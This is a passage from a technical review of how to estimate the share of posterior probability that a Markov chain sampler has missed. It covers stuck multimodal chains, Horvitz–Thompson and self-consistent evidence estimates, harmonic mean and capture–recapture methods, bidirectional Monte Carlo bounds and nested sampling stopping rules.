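The simulations, averaged over 100 runs, showed the same pattern. With windows of 1 and 4, the error did not fall as n grew, but with a window of 8 it did. Lengthening the window further reduced accuracy only slightly, even when the draws were independent. Chains that were more likely to stay in the same state needed longer windows. When the chance of staying was 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best windows among the powers of two were 4, 16 and 64, respectively.

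WingIt was also tested on *A Tale of Two Cities*, with the novel's 136,092 words as the whole population and stretches of consecutive words as samples. The missing mass fell from about 0.45 for stretches of 600 words to about 0.1 for stretches of 19,200. WingIt was accurate throughout, although English prose is not a Markov chain, but every window gave a similar error, including the window of 1. The novel is a mild test for a method meant to cope with samplers that get stuck, because novels rarely repeat a word several times in a row or switch to a different vocabulary halfway through.

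### Two modes and one long run

Pananjady and colleagues treat the WingIt bound as informative only when the run length n is at least 4T. They note that when a run is no longer than the mixing time, no estimator can bring the worst-case error below a fixed constant.

Suppose that a posterior has two modes, each with half of the probability spread evenly over 50 theories. At each step the chain draws afresh from the 50 theories in its current mode, except that with a chance of one in a million it switches to the other mode. The chance that it never switches in 100,000 steps is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. In such a run the chain visits each of the 50 theories in one mode about 2,000 times and none in the other. The methods described so far then give:

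| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 0% |
| WingIt estimate, window of 1,000 steps | 0% |
| McAllester and Schapire's 95% upper bound | 2.9% |
| 95% upper bound from splitting the run in half | 0.006% |
| True missing mass | 50% |

WingIt fails here because every theory in the mode reappears thousands of times outside any reasonable window. The two upper bounds fail because they treat the chain's 100,000 steps as independent draws. When the chain switches modes, the estimates are also almost always close to zero, and in that case they are correct. An estimate near zero therefore does not help distinguish a run that found both modes from a run that found one.

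In the stuck run, the next step has about a one-in-a-million chance of being new, so an estimate near zero would be right for that chance. The error comes from treating it as the probability left unexplored.

The mixing time in this example is about 350,000 steps. The run is less than a third that long, so the theorem does not apply. After four mixing times, or 1.4 million steps, the chain still has a one in four chance of never having switched. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3 million steps.

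The example also shows the limits of a convergence rate. The chain's transition matrix has only two distinct rows, so it has rank 2, and for rank-2 chains Good–Turing's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. But after a million steps the chain still has a 37% chance of being stuck, in which case the error is one half. The constant multiplying 1/n must therefore be at least about 90,000, compared with 0.608 for independent draws.

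Small modes are even harder to find. Suppose the two modes hold 99% and 1% of the probability and the chance of leaving the small one is again one in a million per step. In the long run the chain must enter the small mode as often as it leaves it, so the chance of entering it from the large one is only about one in a hundred million per step. The mixing time is now about 1.4 million steps. After four mixing times, a chain that began in the large mode has still missed the small one about 95% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which limits the absolute error, because estimating the small mode's probability as zero is off by only one percentage point. But that percentage point would matter a great deal if the small mode contained the theories that predict an explosion.

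Skorski's *Missing Mass in Markov Chains* (2020) generalizes this calculation. Let H be the average number of steps the chain needs to reach a set holding at least half of the posterior, for the worst choice of set and starting state. H is comparable to the mixing time and is a million steps in the example with equal modes. Skorski shows that, from any starting state, the chain takes at most 2H/m steps on average to reach a set with posterior probability m, or at most 200H for a 1% mode.

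He then bounds the missing mass from above. Up to a margin that shrinks as n/H grows, it is at most

Σ p × e^(−c·n·p/H)

where the sum runs over all theories, p is the posterior of each, and c is a fixed constant. For independent draws the corresponding sum is close to Σ p × e^(−n·p), so dependence again reduces the effective number of draws, here by a factor of H/c.

The proof for Markov chains could not reuse the argument for independent draws, which relies on the fact that missing one theory makes the sampler more likely to have visited another. If a chain can reach theory A only through theory B and it has missed B, it must also have missed A, unless it started at A.

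### Can the run reveal its own mixing time?

Choosing a window requires some idea of the mixing time, which is rarely known. Pananjady and colleagues propose a way to choose the window from the data:

1. Divide the run into thirds and find the share of draws in the last third whose species do not appear in the first third.
2. Compute WingIt on the first third alone, with windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on.
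3. Choose the smallest window for which the squared difference between the two figures is at most τ divided by the length of a third.

In their simulations, the chosen window usually did nearly as well as the best one, though very sticky chains needed much longer runs. Their justification is only heuristic. It assumes that the run is much longer than the mixing time, so that the first and last thirds are nearly independent.

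A run stuck in one of the two equal modes violates that assumption. Every theory in the last third also appears in the first, so the share of new draws is zero. The WingIt estimate from the first third is also zero, even with a window of 1. The procedure therefore selects the shortest window, which suits independent draws, and the final estimate is zero.

Another approach is to estimate the mixing time itself. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, prove that this can take a very long run. They compare two chains with two states each. Both move from the first state to the second with the same small probability q, but one returns with probability 1 − q and the other with probability 1/2, so they mix at different speeds. A run of up to 1/(4q) steps that starts in the first state has at least a 3/4 chance of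 never leaving it, and such a run gives no information about which chain produced it.

The same reasoning applies to a posterior whose second mode the chain has never visited. The chain has a 90% chance of behaving identically for 100,000 steps on a posterior with two equal modes and on one with only the first mode. After such a run, the missing mass is 50% for the two-mode posterior and zero for the one-mode posterior, so any estimate from the run, including one from a counting formula, is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. An upper bound that is valid 95% of the time for the two-mode posterior has to be at least 50% in about 94% of the runs that stay in the first mode. It must therefore be just as high in most runs on the one-mode posterior, where the chain has missed nothing.

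Hsu and colleagues construct a confidence interval for the mixing time that uses only the run, and its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It works for reversible chains, which include the Metropolis algorithm, but the method needs a complete list of the states. It estimates the probability of moving from each state to every other state. If a state has no visits, its probabilities are undetermined and the interval stays wide. In the two-mode example, an analyst with a list of all 100 theories would see that 50 had no visits, but could also calculate the missing mass exactly by adding up the 100 weights, without sampling.

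The method is impractical for a longer list of states. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, and the number of steps needed to estimate the mixing time T accurately is roughly T divided by the posterior probability of the least probable state. The variable-selection problem has 2^100 subsets, so the estimate would take at least 10^30 mixing times.

The designer of a sampler knows its rule for moving between theories, unlike an analyst who only observes a run. In principle, the designer could use the rule to prove that the chain mixes within a certain number of steps, which would make the counting bounds usable. But this is not a general solution. Hsu and colleagues cite work from 2011 showing that many problems of diagnosing convergence are computationally hard when the chain's rule is given as a compact program and the number of states is exponentially large. Without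 a proof, evidence about an unvisited mode has to come from outside the run, for instance from chains started at many different points.

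## Estimates that use each theory's known weight

Anyone sampling a posterior learns the exact weight of each theory drawn, even if it is drawn only once, whereas an ecologist who nets a butterfly can judge how common its species is only from how often that species turns up.

George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, looked for a small portfolio of stocks that would track the S&P 500 index. Their 50 candidate stocks gave about 10^15 possible subsets. A run of 450,000 steps found 789 subsets whose weights were within a factor of about 150 of the highest, many of them visited only once. Visit counts cannot rank the subsets visited once, but the weights rank them exactly, because the ratio of two weights equals the ratio of the two posterior probabilities.

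Turning the weights into a missing mass still requires an estimate of the evidence, Z.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Survey statisticians often give some people a higher chance of being sampled than others. To estimate a total, they divide each sampled person's value by that person's chance of being sampled and add the results. Someone with a one-in-four chance counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar people the survey missed. The estimate is right on average as long as everyone has some chance of being sampled. The method is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who analysed it in 1952, although Braams notes that they treated the basic formula as already classical.

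He applies it to the evidence. A theory of weight w has posterior probability w/Z, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − w/Z)^n, which is close to e^(−nw/Z). Its chance of being seen is one minus that. Dividing each found weight by this chance and adding up gives an estimate of the total weight:

Z = Σ w / (1 − e^(−nw/Z)), summed over the theories found

Z appears on both sides of the equation, which can be solved by repeated substitution. Suppose that ten draws find three theories with weights 6, 3 and 1. Substituting their sum, Z = 10, into the right-hand side gives 10.75, substituting 10.75 gives 10.87, and further rounds settle at 10.89.

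| Weight | Expected number of draws | Chance of being seen | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 6.024 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 93.6% | 3.204 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 60.1% | 1.665 |
| Total: 10 | | | 10.893 |

The found weight is 10, so the estimated missing mass is 1 − 10/10.89, or about 8%. Most of this estimate comes from the theory of weight 1. A theory like that had only a 60% chance of appearing, which suggests that others like it exist but did not appear. With (1 − w/Z)^n in place of the exponential, which Braams slightly prefers, Z is 10.72 and the missing mass is about 7%.

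In the pipeline example, the equation gives a missing mass of 0.08, compared with 0.10 from Good–Turing and a true value of 0.16. The sample happened to miss theory 9, which is more probable than two of the theories it found, and this cannot be inferred from the weights of the found theories.

The same weighting improves the probability estimates for theories already found. In *Finite population estimators in stochastic search variable selection*, Clyde and Ghosh proved that rescaling over the visited models (dividing by V) is generally biased, and that this bias can be the main source of error. They use a ratio of two Horvitz–Thompson sums instead, and report smaller errors than with rescaling or visit frequencies. Dividing by the Z from Braams's equation gives theory 3 in the pipeline a probability of 0.33, which is closer to the true 0.30 than the estimates from rescaling and visit frequency.

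### When no theory repeats

Each term in the sum is larger than Z/n, whatever the weight w. If n draws find n different theories, the sum has n terms and always exceeds Z, so no finite Z solves the equation. With each round of the calculation, the estimate of Z grows without limit, and the estimated missing mass approaches 100%.

Braams (2025) proved in *A Better Linear Unbiased Estimator for Averages over Discrete Structures* that the equation has exactly one finite solution when some but not all draws repeat, so one repeat is enough to give an estimate. But the first few repeats change the estimate a lot. If ten draws find theories of equal weight, the estimate of Z is about 47 times that weight with one repeat and about 22 times with two.

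Finding how many draws it takes to see repeats is a version of the birthday problem. *Better Sum Estimation via Weighted Sampling* (2021) estimates the total weight, Z, from matching pairs alone. Each pair of draws scores 1/w if both are the same theory, of weight w, and zero otherwise. Two draws both give that theory with probability (w/Z)², so the average score is Σ (w/Z)² × (1/w), which is 1/Z. If the three theories above appeared 6, 3 and 1 times, there would be 15 matching pairs of the first, which has weight 6, and 3 of the second, which has weight 3. The scores would add up to 15/6 + 3/3 = 3.5 over 45 pairs, which puts Z at about 12.9.

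This method needs on the order of √k/ε draws to estimate the total to within a fraction ε with k theories, and no method can do better in the worst case, where many theories have similar weight. For the 2^100 subsets in the variable-selection problem, √k is about 10^15. Repeats appear much sooner when the posterior is concentrated on a few theories.

In a continuous space no exact position recurs, and Braams (2025) calls his procedure "completely useless" there as it stands. Grouping positions into cells would create repeats, but each cell's total weight would then be unknown. He looked for a general solution to this problem but did not find one.

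### Averaging over the counts

The self-consistent equation uses the number of draws but not how often each theory appeared. It can ignore these counts because they give no further information about the missing mass once we know which theories the sampler found, their weights and the number of draws.

The Good–Turing estimate includes this noise. Among samples of ten draws that find exactly the three theories with weights 6, 3 and 1, about 33% contain no singletons, 60% contain one and 7% contain two. Good–Turing therefore returns 0%, 10% or 20%, although the evidence about the missing mass is the same. Braams replaces the number of singletons with its average over all such samples, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization. This average is 0.75, so the estimate is 7.5% in every case.

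The exact average is expensive to compute for many theories. Braams therefore uses an approximation in which the count of each theory varies independently. A theory with x = nw/Z expected draws, given that it appeared at all, is a singleton with probability x/(e^x − 1). Adding these up and dividing by n gives

missing mass = Σ (w/Z) / (e^(nw/Z) − 1), summed over the theories found

In the example this is 8.2%, the same as before. The two estimates agree exactly because requiring the found and missing shares to add up to 1 turns this formula into the self-consistent equation for Z.

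The formula helps when a sample has no singletons, in which case Good–Turing returns zero. In the earlier example of 143 equally likely theories and 1,000 draws, the new estimate is about 0.09% whether the sampler found all 143 or missed one. That is also the average missing mass over many such samples, but in any one sample the missing mass is either zero or at least 0.7%. Averaging removes the noise in the counts but not the randomness in which theories the sampler found.

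### The harmonic mean

Dividing by the chance of inclusion can give an estimate that is correct on average but far off on every draw. Clyde's *In Search of Basu's Elephants* retells a story about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, a typical one, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, which picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other elephants with probability 1/4,900. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 4 × 100/99, or about 4.04 tonnes, if Sambo is picked, and 4 × 4,900, or 19,600 tonnes, if any other elephant is.

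Braams's equation avoids this because a theory's chance of being seen rises with its weight, which keeps each term between Z/n and Z/n + w. The harmonic mean estimator has no such protection. It starts from a function h whose total H over all theories is known, such as the prior, which adds up to 1. With c as the number of times that the sampler drew each theory, the estimate is

Z = nH / Σ c × h/w

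If h is the prior, h/w is one over the likelihood, and the estimate of Z is the harmonic mean of the likelihoods of the draws. The average of 1/likelihood over the draws has expected value 1/Z, because the posterior average of 1/likelihood is Σ (prior × likelihood / Z) / likelihood, which equals 1/Z when the prior sums to 1.

In the pipeline example, the twenty draws give an estimated Z of 0.144 and an estimated missing mass of 42%. The true Z is 0.100. Suppose a 21st draw finds theory 8, whose likelihood is only 0.01. This adds 100 to the sum of inverse likelihoods, which was 139. The estimated Z falls to 0.088 and the estimated missing mass to 2%, although the true missing mass has only fallen from 16% to 14%.

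Theories with a large prior and a small likelihood cause this instability. Suppose two theories each have prior 1/2, with likelihoods of 1 and one in a billion. A run of ordinary length almost never draws the unlikely theory, so the estimate of Z is usually 1, twice the true value. If the unlikely theory appears once in 1,000 draws, the estimate drops to about one in a million. The variance of 1/likelihood is about a billion, and it grows without limit as the smaller likelihood approaches zero. Braams calls the estimator, used in isolation, "a terrible tool to estimate the partition function". Averaging over the counts does not help, because the harmful terms come from theories seen once.

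Choosing an h that is zero wherever the weight w is small makes the method usable, because h/w then stays bounded. Physicists and statisticians also use this formula with an h close in shape to the posterior, and call it reciprocal importance sampling. *Easily Computed Marginal Likelihoods from Posterior Simulation Using the THAMES Estimator* (Metodiev, Perrot-Dockès and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that uses only the weights of the sampled points and needs no further simulation.

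### A known total at one end and repeats at the other

Physicists often sample a system at several temperatures. At a high temperature all states are almost equally likely, and the total weight is easy to calculate. At a low temperature the probability is concentrated in a few states, so the sampler keeps returning to them. The Bayesian counterpart raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At power 0 only the prior remains, and its total weight is 1.

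Established methods such as annealing start from the known total at the hot end. Braams proposes to use the repeats at the cold end as well. The sampler draws from a mixture of all the temperatures, and Z now stands for the total weight of the mixture. With a known total H for some function h, such as the hot distribution, Z solves

1 = Σ [γh/H + (1 − γ)w/Z] / (chance of being seen), summed over the theories found

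The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on each source. At γ = 1 it uses only the known total, and at γ = 0 it is the self-consistent equation again. Once Z is known, the total at any temperature is the sum of each found theory's weight at that temperature divided by the same chance of being seen. The cold end can serve as an anchor even if the most probable state is unknown. But the repeats come only from peaks the sampler has found, and a cold sampler stuck in the wrong peak also produces repeats.

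Braams leaves the choice of γ to applied work and invites studies that combine his equation with multi-temperature sampling. He has tested the equation only on artificial distributions over 96-bit integers, and he describes the results as consistent with expectations.

He also wanted a probability distribution for the missing mass, since an estimate alone doesn't indicate its own error. Resampling the data shows how much the estimate would vary, but not how far it is from the truth. He therefore treats the weights themselves as random draws from a statistical model. The model's parameter α controls how closely the weights follow a base distribution chosen in advance. For a fixed α, the missing mass has an explicit distribution with mean αY/(α + n), where Y is the share of the base distribution that belongs to unseen theories.

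The model gives a finite answer even when no draw repeats, but the answer depends heavily on α. If the pipeline's prior is the base distribution, Y is 0.4, and after twenty draws the mean unexplored probability is about 4% for α = 2 and 29% for α = 50. Braams fits α to the data numerically and finds the result less transparent than he had hoped. It remains open whether a different model, such as one with heavier tails, would give a similar distribution.

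### Two runs and a marked set

George and McCulloch had a simpler way to estimate Z in 1997. They make a short first run and fix the set A of models that it visits. They then make a longer run and count the share of its steps that land in A. This share estimates the posterior probability of A, and A's total weight is known exactly, so

Z = (weight of A) / (share of steps in A)

Suppose A has a total weight of 0.02 and the second run spends 4,000 of its 10,000 steps there. Then A holds about 40% of the probability, and Z is about 0.05. If all the models visited in the second run have a combined weight of 0.03, the run has covered about 60% of the posterior and missed about 40%.

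This is the harmonic mean formula with h equal to the weight inside A and zero outside. Each draw adds either 1 or 0 to the sum, so rare theories cannot add very large terms. For m independent draws, the relative error of the estimate is about √((1 − a)/(am)), where a is the posterior probability of A. In the example that is 1.2%, and it would be 4.4% if A held only 5% of the probability. A Markov chain has larger errors because its draws are correlated. On three simulated problems small enough to enumerate, the estimated share of posterior probability visited was within about 4 percentage points of the exact share.

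The set A has to come from a separate run. If A consisted of the models visited in the second run, every step of that run would be in A, and the estimated missing mass would always be zero.

Ecologists use the same design to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release 100 fish, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the lake has about 500 fish. George and McCulloch similarly mark a set of theories and measure how often the sampler catches them again, but they estimate the population's total weight instead of its number. This removes a well-known weakness of the ecological method. Some fish are easier to catch than others and so are more likely to be in both catches, which makes the population look too small. A sampler also catches some theories more easily than others, but exactly in proportion to their weight, which is the quantity being added up.

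Known weights also tighten the upper bound on unexplored probability that comes from splitting a sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent draws, the theories found in the first 500 had, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the probability. If the theories that appeared only in the last 500 together weigh 1% as much, all the theories found have at least 1.01 × 95% of the probability, and the bound on the unexplored share falls from 5% to about 4%. The confidence level stays at 95% because the ratio of the weights is exact.

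### A mode that produced no draws

The stuck chain described earlier stayed in one of two equal modes for 100,000 steps and drew each of that mode's 50 theories about 2,000 times. If every theory has weight 1, the found weight is 50 and the true Z is 100.

The self-consistent equation puts the missing mass at e^(−2000), which is effectively zero. The method based on matching pairs also gives a Z of about 50. George and McCulloch's method has the same problem if both runs start in the same mode. The first run marks all 50 theories in that mode, the second never leaves them, and the estimated missing mass is zero. If the second run starts in the other mode and stays there, it never visits a marked theory and the estimate of Z is infinite, which at least shows that something is wrong.

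This happens partly because the equation assumes independence. It calculates each theory's chance of being seen from its weight alone, which gives almost 100% for any theory in the second mode, but the chain has only about a 10% chance of switching modes during the run. An analyst who somehow knew this could divide by the correct chance, but that would repeat the circus statistician's mistake. The estimate of Z would be about 575 in the one run in ten that switches, and still 50 in the other nine, because a theory that never appears adds nothing to the sum.

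Known weights help once a chain has found both modes. Suppose two modes are equally probable, and a chain of 100,000 steps first switches to the second at step 95,000 and stays there. Visit frequencies would put the second mode's probability at 5%, but comparing the weights immediately shows that the modes are equally probable. If the chain has no draws from a mode, though, there are no weights to compare.

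The harmonic mean is a partial exception, because the known total H covers every theory, including those the sampler has never reached. But in a long run confined to a set of theories S, the average of prior/weight over the draws approaches the prior probability of S divided by V, so the estimated missing mass is one minus the prior probability of S. In the two-mode example, this gives the correct 50% if the prior is split evenly between the modes. If the visited mode holds 90% of the prior, and the other makes up for its smaller prior with a higher likelihood, the estimate is 10% but the true missing mass is still 50%. Subtracting the summed priors of the visited theories from one gives the same estimate without a sampler, so the estimate doesn't depend on how well the unvisited theories fit the data.

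## Comparing the weight found with the total evidence

Another way to measure the missing mass, 1 − V/Z, is to estimate the evidence, Z, separately and compare it with the weight found, V. This works only if the estimate of Z includes the modes the sampler missed, and most methods of estimating Z can miss the same modes.

### Adding up the modes

When each theory is a separate item, such as a subset of variables, V is a sum of weights. In a continuous space the analyst needs the total weight of each mode, which is an integral over a region. There are three common ways to calculate it.

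The Laplace approximation treats the mode as a bell curve. With one parameter, the mode's weight is roughly its peak height times √(2π/c), where c measures how sharply the log density bends downwards at the peak. With d parameters, c becomes a matrix A and the formula is height × √((2π)^d / det A). The approximation can underestimate or overestimate the weight. The peak x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, has weight 1, but the approximation gives 0.92. The peak 1 − x², for x between −1 and 1, has weight 1.33, but the approximation gives 1.77. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) warns that the approximation gives no upper bound on its own error.

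Bridge sampling corrects for the mode's real shape. It uses draws from the mode and draws from a reference distribution g whose total is known to be 1, such as a bell curve fitted to the mode. For any function h that is positive where the two overlap, the mode's weight is

(average of w × h over draws from g) / (average of g × h over draws from the mode)

where w is the weight inside the mode and zero outside it. The third way is to run a separate sampler that stays inside the mode's region and apply any method for estimating Z to that region alone.

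Errors in V matter more here than when ranking modes. If the Laplace approximation is 8% too low for every mode, the modes' relative shares are still correct, because only differences in error between modes affect them, as Xu (2026) proves in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*. But if we compare V with an independent and accurate Z, a sampler that missed nothing will appear to have missed 8%. An approximation that is too high can hide a missing mode.

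The number of modes can also be enormous. *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling* (Martiniani, Stevenson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cluster of 31 atoms with about 3 × 10^15 distinct stable arrangements. Only a few dozen of them matter at low temperature, so summing over those works well, but at high temperature the sum often has to include far too many arrangements to be practical.

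In some models, even the weight of a single theory is uncertain. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) discusses likelihoods that have their own unknown normalizing constant. In that case, both V and Z are estimates.

### What a bound on Z implies

If Z is at most U, the missing mass is at most 1 − V/U. If Z is at least L, the missing mass is at least 1 − V/L. In the pipeline example, V is 0.084, so if Z is at least 0.095, at least about 12% of the probability is missing, and if Z is at most 0.105, no more than 20% is missing. Proving that little probability is missing therefore requires an upper bound on Z.

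Upper bounds are harder to get. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, point out that a lower bound only requires finding regions of high posterior probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more probability anywhere else.

Most of this literature works with the natural logarithm of Z, because Z can vary over many orders of magnitude. The unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of 2.718. This table converts the gap between an upper bound U and the found weight V into a bound on the missing mass:

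| ln U − ln V (nats) | Missing mass is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Choosing between models usually requires much less accuracy than bounding the missing mass. *Importance Nested Sampling and the MultiNest Algorithm* (2013) gives about 0.5 nats as the accuracy that practical applications usually require. A gap of that size allows a missing mass of up to 39%.

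### Why estimates of Z usually fall short

The simplest estimate of Z is the average likelihood of theories drawn from the prior. Suppose a narrow peak has a prior probability of one in a million and a likelihood of 1, and every other theory has a likelihood of 10^−7. Z is then about 1.1 × 10^−6. With 1,000 draws from the prior, the estimate is 10^−7 in 99.9% of cases, which is 11 times too low. In the remaining 0.1% it is about 900 times too high, so the estimate is correct on average even though no single run gives a value close to Z. If a posterior sampler has also missed the peak, V is about 10^−7 as well, and the comparison suggests that the sampler has missed nothing when it has missed 91% of the posterior probability.

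Annealed importance sampling replaces the single jump from prior to posterior with many small steps:

1. Draw a theory from the prior and set a running weight to 1.
2. Raise the power on the likelihood slightly, starting from 0, and multiply the running weight by the current theory's likelihood raised to the size of the increase.
3. Take one or more Markov chain steps that suit the new distribution.
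4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the power reaches 1.

The final running weight equals Z on average, however slowly the Markov chain mixes, but slow mixing makes the estimate vary more from run to run.

Markov's inequality turns any such estimate into a lower bound. If a quantity is never negative and averages Z, the chance that it exceeds 20Z is at most 1/20, so one twentieth of the estimate is a 95% lower bound on Z. If a single run gives 100 times V, then with 95% confidence Z is at least 5V and at least 80% of the probability is missing. Several independent runs give a tighter bound. With five runs, we can divide the smallest estimate by 1.82, instead of dividing a single estimate by 20. The inequality can't give an upper bound, however many runs we use, because it allows every estimate to be far too low.

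Xu tested this on neural networks trained to draw from a known weight function. He proves that the importance-sampling estimate of Z from such a network's own draws averages Z(1 − m), where m is the missing mass. Dividing that average by a reliable Z would give 1 − m, and so m exactly. He estimated the reference Z with sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of annealing that runs many draws in parallel, duplicating those with large weights and dropping those with small ones.

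On a test problem with 32 modes stretched to very different widths, the resulting estimate of the missing mass was wrong by 29 percentage points on average when the reference run used 70% as much computation as training the network. The error was still 11 points when the reference run used 2.8 times the training computation. At small budgets, the reference Z was often below the network's own estimate, and the calculated missing mass was then exactly zero.

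### Annealing in both directions

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015, obtains the upper bound by running annealing backwards. The reverse run starts from an exact draw from the posterior and lowers the power on the likelihood from 1 to 0, dividing the running weight by the likelihood factors. The final weight has expected value 1/Z. By Markov's inequality, it has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 20/Z, so 20 divided by the weight is a 95% upper bound on Z.

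An exact draw is hard to get, since anyone who could draw exactly from the posterior would not need the sampler. But we can get one by simulating the data. In the pipeline example, we could draw a section from the prior, say section 4, and then simulate pressure readings for a leak there. Each pair of section and readings is as probable this way as it would be if we drew the readings first and then a section from their posterior, so section 4 is an exact posterior draw for the simulated readings. This doesn't work for real readings, because we don't know which section produced them. Grosse and colleagues mention some models, such as the Ising model of magnetism, for which special algorithms can draw exactly without simulated data.

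They tested the method on three models: one that sorts data into clusters, one that approximates a table of numbers by a simpler (low-rank) table, and one that describes each item by a list of yes-or-no attributes. Each simulated dataset had 50 items with 25 measurements each. With the longest annealing runs, the forward and reverse estimates agreed to within 1 nat on all three. The researchers then used the midpoint as the true value for judging other methods. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared) and the running time:

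| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 7.0 nats in 38 s | 4.6 nats in 10 s | 5.7 nats in 51 s |
| Low-rank | 8.6 nats in 1.6 s | Above 10 nats | Above 10 nats |
| Attributes | 7.5 nats in 16.5 min | 4.7 nats in 69 min | 9.0 nats in 15 min |

They aimed for an error under 10 nats, which they judged sufficient to tell these kinds of model apart. Even the best result, an error of 4.6 nats, puts Z off by a factor of 100, so an estimate of that quality gives almost no information about the missing mass. On the cluster model, the average likelihood of prior draws was far too low and the harmonic mean far too high, and running either for 100 times longer barely helped.

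The guarantee from Markov's inequality is also weaker than the close agreement between the two estimates suggests. If k independent exact draws each start a reverse run, the largest estimate times 20^(1/k) is a 95% upper bound on Z. Even when every estimate equals V, this bound allows a missing mass of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 95% for one draw and 5% for 59 draws. Counting the draws gives the same limit without annealing, because if 59 independent exact draws all land in the found modes, the ordinary 95% upper limit on the probability elsewhere is 5%.

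*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) uses the gap between the two estimates to judge the sampler. On average, the gap in nats is at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of the sampler's final draws differs from the posterior. The paper checks this on 7 × 7 grids small enough to calculate everything exactly. One of these grids, "Barrier", has four modes separated by cells of very low weight, and one mode has 87% of the probability.

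| Grid | True divergence | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, easy to explore | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Random weights, hard to explore | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

A small gap limits how much of the posterior the sampler can miss. If the divergence is at most 0.07, any region with 10% of the posterior must receive at least 3.5% of the runs, so the chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is under 3%. The method also exposed a bug in the programming language WebPPL. The reverse estimates came out well below the forward ones, which the theory rules out, because of a faulty routine for sampling from a multivariate Gaussian.

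### Starting from a found mode

With real data, the obvious substitute for an exact draw is a draw from a mode the sampler has already found. This changes the quantity that the bound applies to. Suppose the reverse runs start from exact draws within one mode of weight V. By the definition of the reverse run, the final weight averages a/V, where a is the chance that a forward annealing run ends in that mode. The reverse runs therefore estimate V/a.

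If forward annealing never reaches a hidden mode, a is 1 and the forward and reverse estimates both equal V. The calculated missing mass is then zero, even if the hidden mode has half of the probability. Agreement between the two estimates only shows that both directions explored the same region.

When forward runs do reach other modes, V/a can be too high or too low. If forward runs in a grid like Barrier end equally often in each of the four modes, reverse runs from the large mode give an estimate of 3.5Z, which is a loose but valid upper limit on Z. Reverse runs from one of the small modes, each with about 4% of the probability, give an estimate of 0.17Z, which is too low to be an upper limit.

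Grosse and colleagues criticise a related method that starts the reverse run from an arbitrary reference distribution. In their example, a theory has posterior probability 0.9, the sampler gives it 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1. The calculated divergence is −0.88, although a true divergence cannot be negative.

Grosse and colleagues propose a protocol for real data. The analyst estimates the model's general settings, such as the noise level, from the real data, simulates a dataset with those settings, and runs annealing in both directions on the simulated data. The analyst also checks that forward annealing behaves similarly on the real and simulated data. In a regression test, the two forward curves levelled off at about the same rate. Grosse and colleagues describe the check as heuristic and say they would prefer a stronger one. It indicates whether the sampler works well on data of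 this kind, but a hidden mode peculiar to the real data would not appear in the simulation.

Recent work on neural samplers also depends on exact draws. It bounds ln Z from below and above by averaging the logarithm of an importance weight, over the sampler's own draws for the lower bound and over draws from the posterior for the upper bound. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) notes that the lower bound can look good when the sampler has collapsed onto a few modes, while the upper bound penalises missing probability. But *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) reports the upper bound only for targets that can be sampled directly, and *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) computes it from ground-truth data. If the draws come from a single found mode, the "upper bound" is only guaranteed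 to exceed ln V.

### Nested sampling's stopping rule

Nested sampling estimates Z in a single run and also estimates how much of Z remains. It starts with K "live" points drawn from the prior. Each step removes the live point with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the region of the prior where the likelihood is higher. Each step multiplies the prior mass of that region by about K/(K + 1). The estimate of Z is the sum of each removed point's likelihood times the prior mass cut off at that step.

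When a nested sampling run stops, some prior mass X remains inside the last likelihood threshold. *Multimodal nested sampling* (2007) multiplies X by the highest likelihood among the live points and says one can "safely assume" that the product is the most this remaining mass could add to the evidence Z. Its run stops when adding this amount would change ln Z by less than 0.1.

The rule can miss a narrow peak that is taller than any point found so far. Suppose the evidence so far is 0.1, the remaining prior mass X is 0.001 and the best live point has a likelihood of 1. The rule puts the remaining evidence at 0.001, or 1% of the total, and the run stops. If the remaining region also contains a peak with a prior mass of 10^−9 and a likelihood of 10^9, the peak's weight is 1, ten times the evidence found. With 400 live points spread evenly over the remaining prior mass, the chance that any of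 them is in the peak is 400 × 10^−9/0.001, or 0.04%. In almost every run, the rule therefore gives a missing share of at most 1% when the true share is 91%.

The highest likelihood found can be far below the maximum even for a single smooth peak. According to *aeons* (2023), a run with d parameters typically stops at a threshold d/(2e) nats below the maximum log-likelihood. For 100 parameters that is 18 nats, or a factor of about 10^8 in likelihood. This usually does little harm, because the region of higher likelihood has little prior mass. In a test with 128 parameters, however, *Improving Gradient-guided Nested Sampling for Posterior Inference* (2023) found that the usual stopping rule ended the run too early and underestimated Z.

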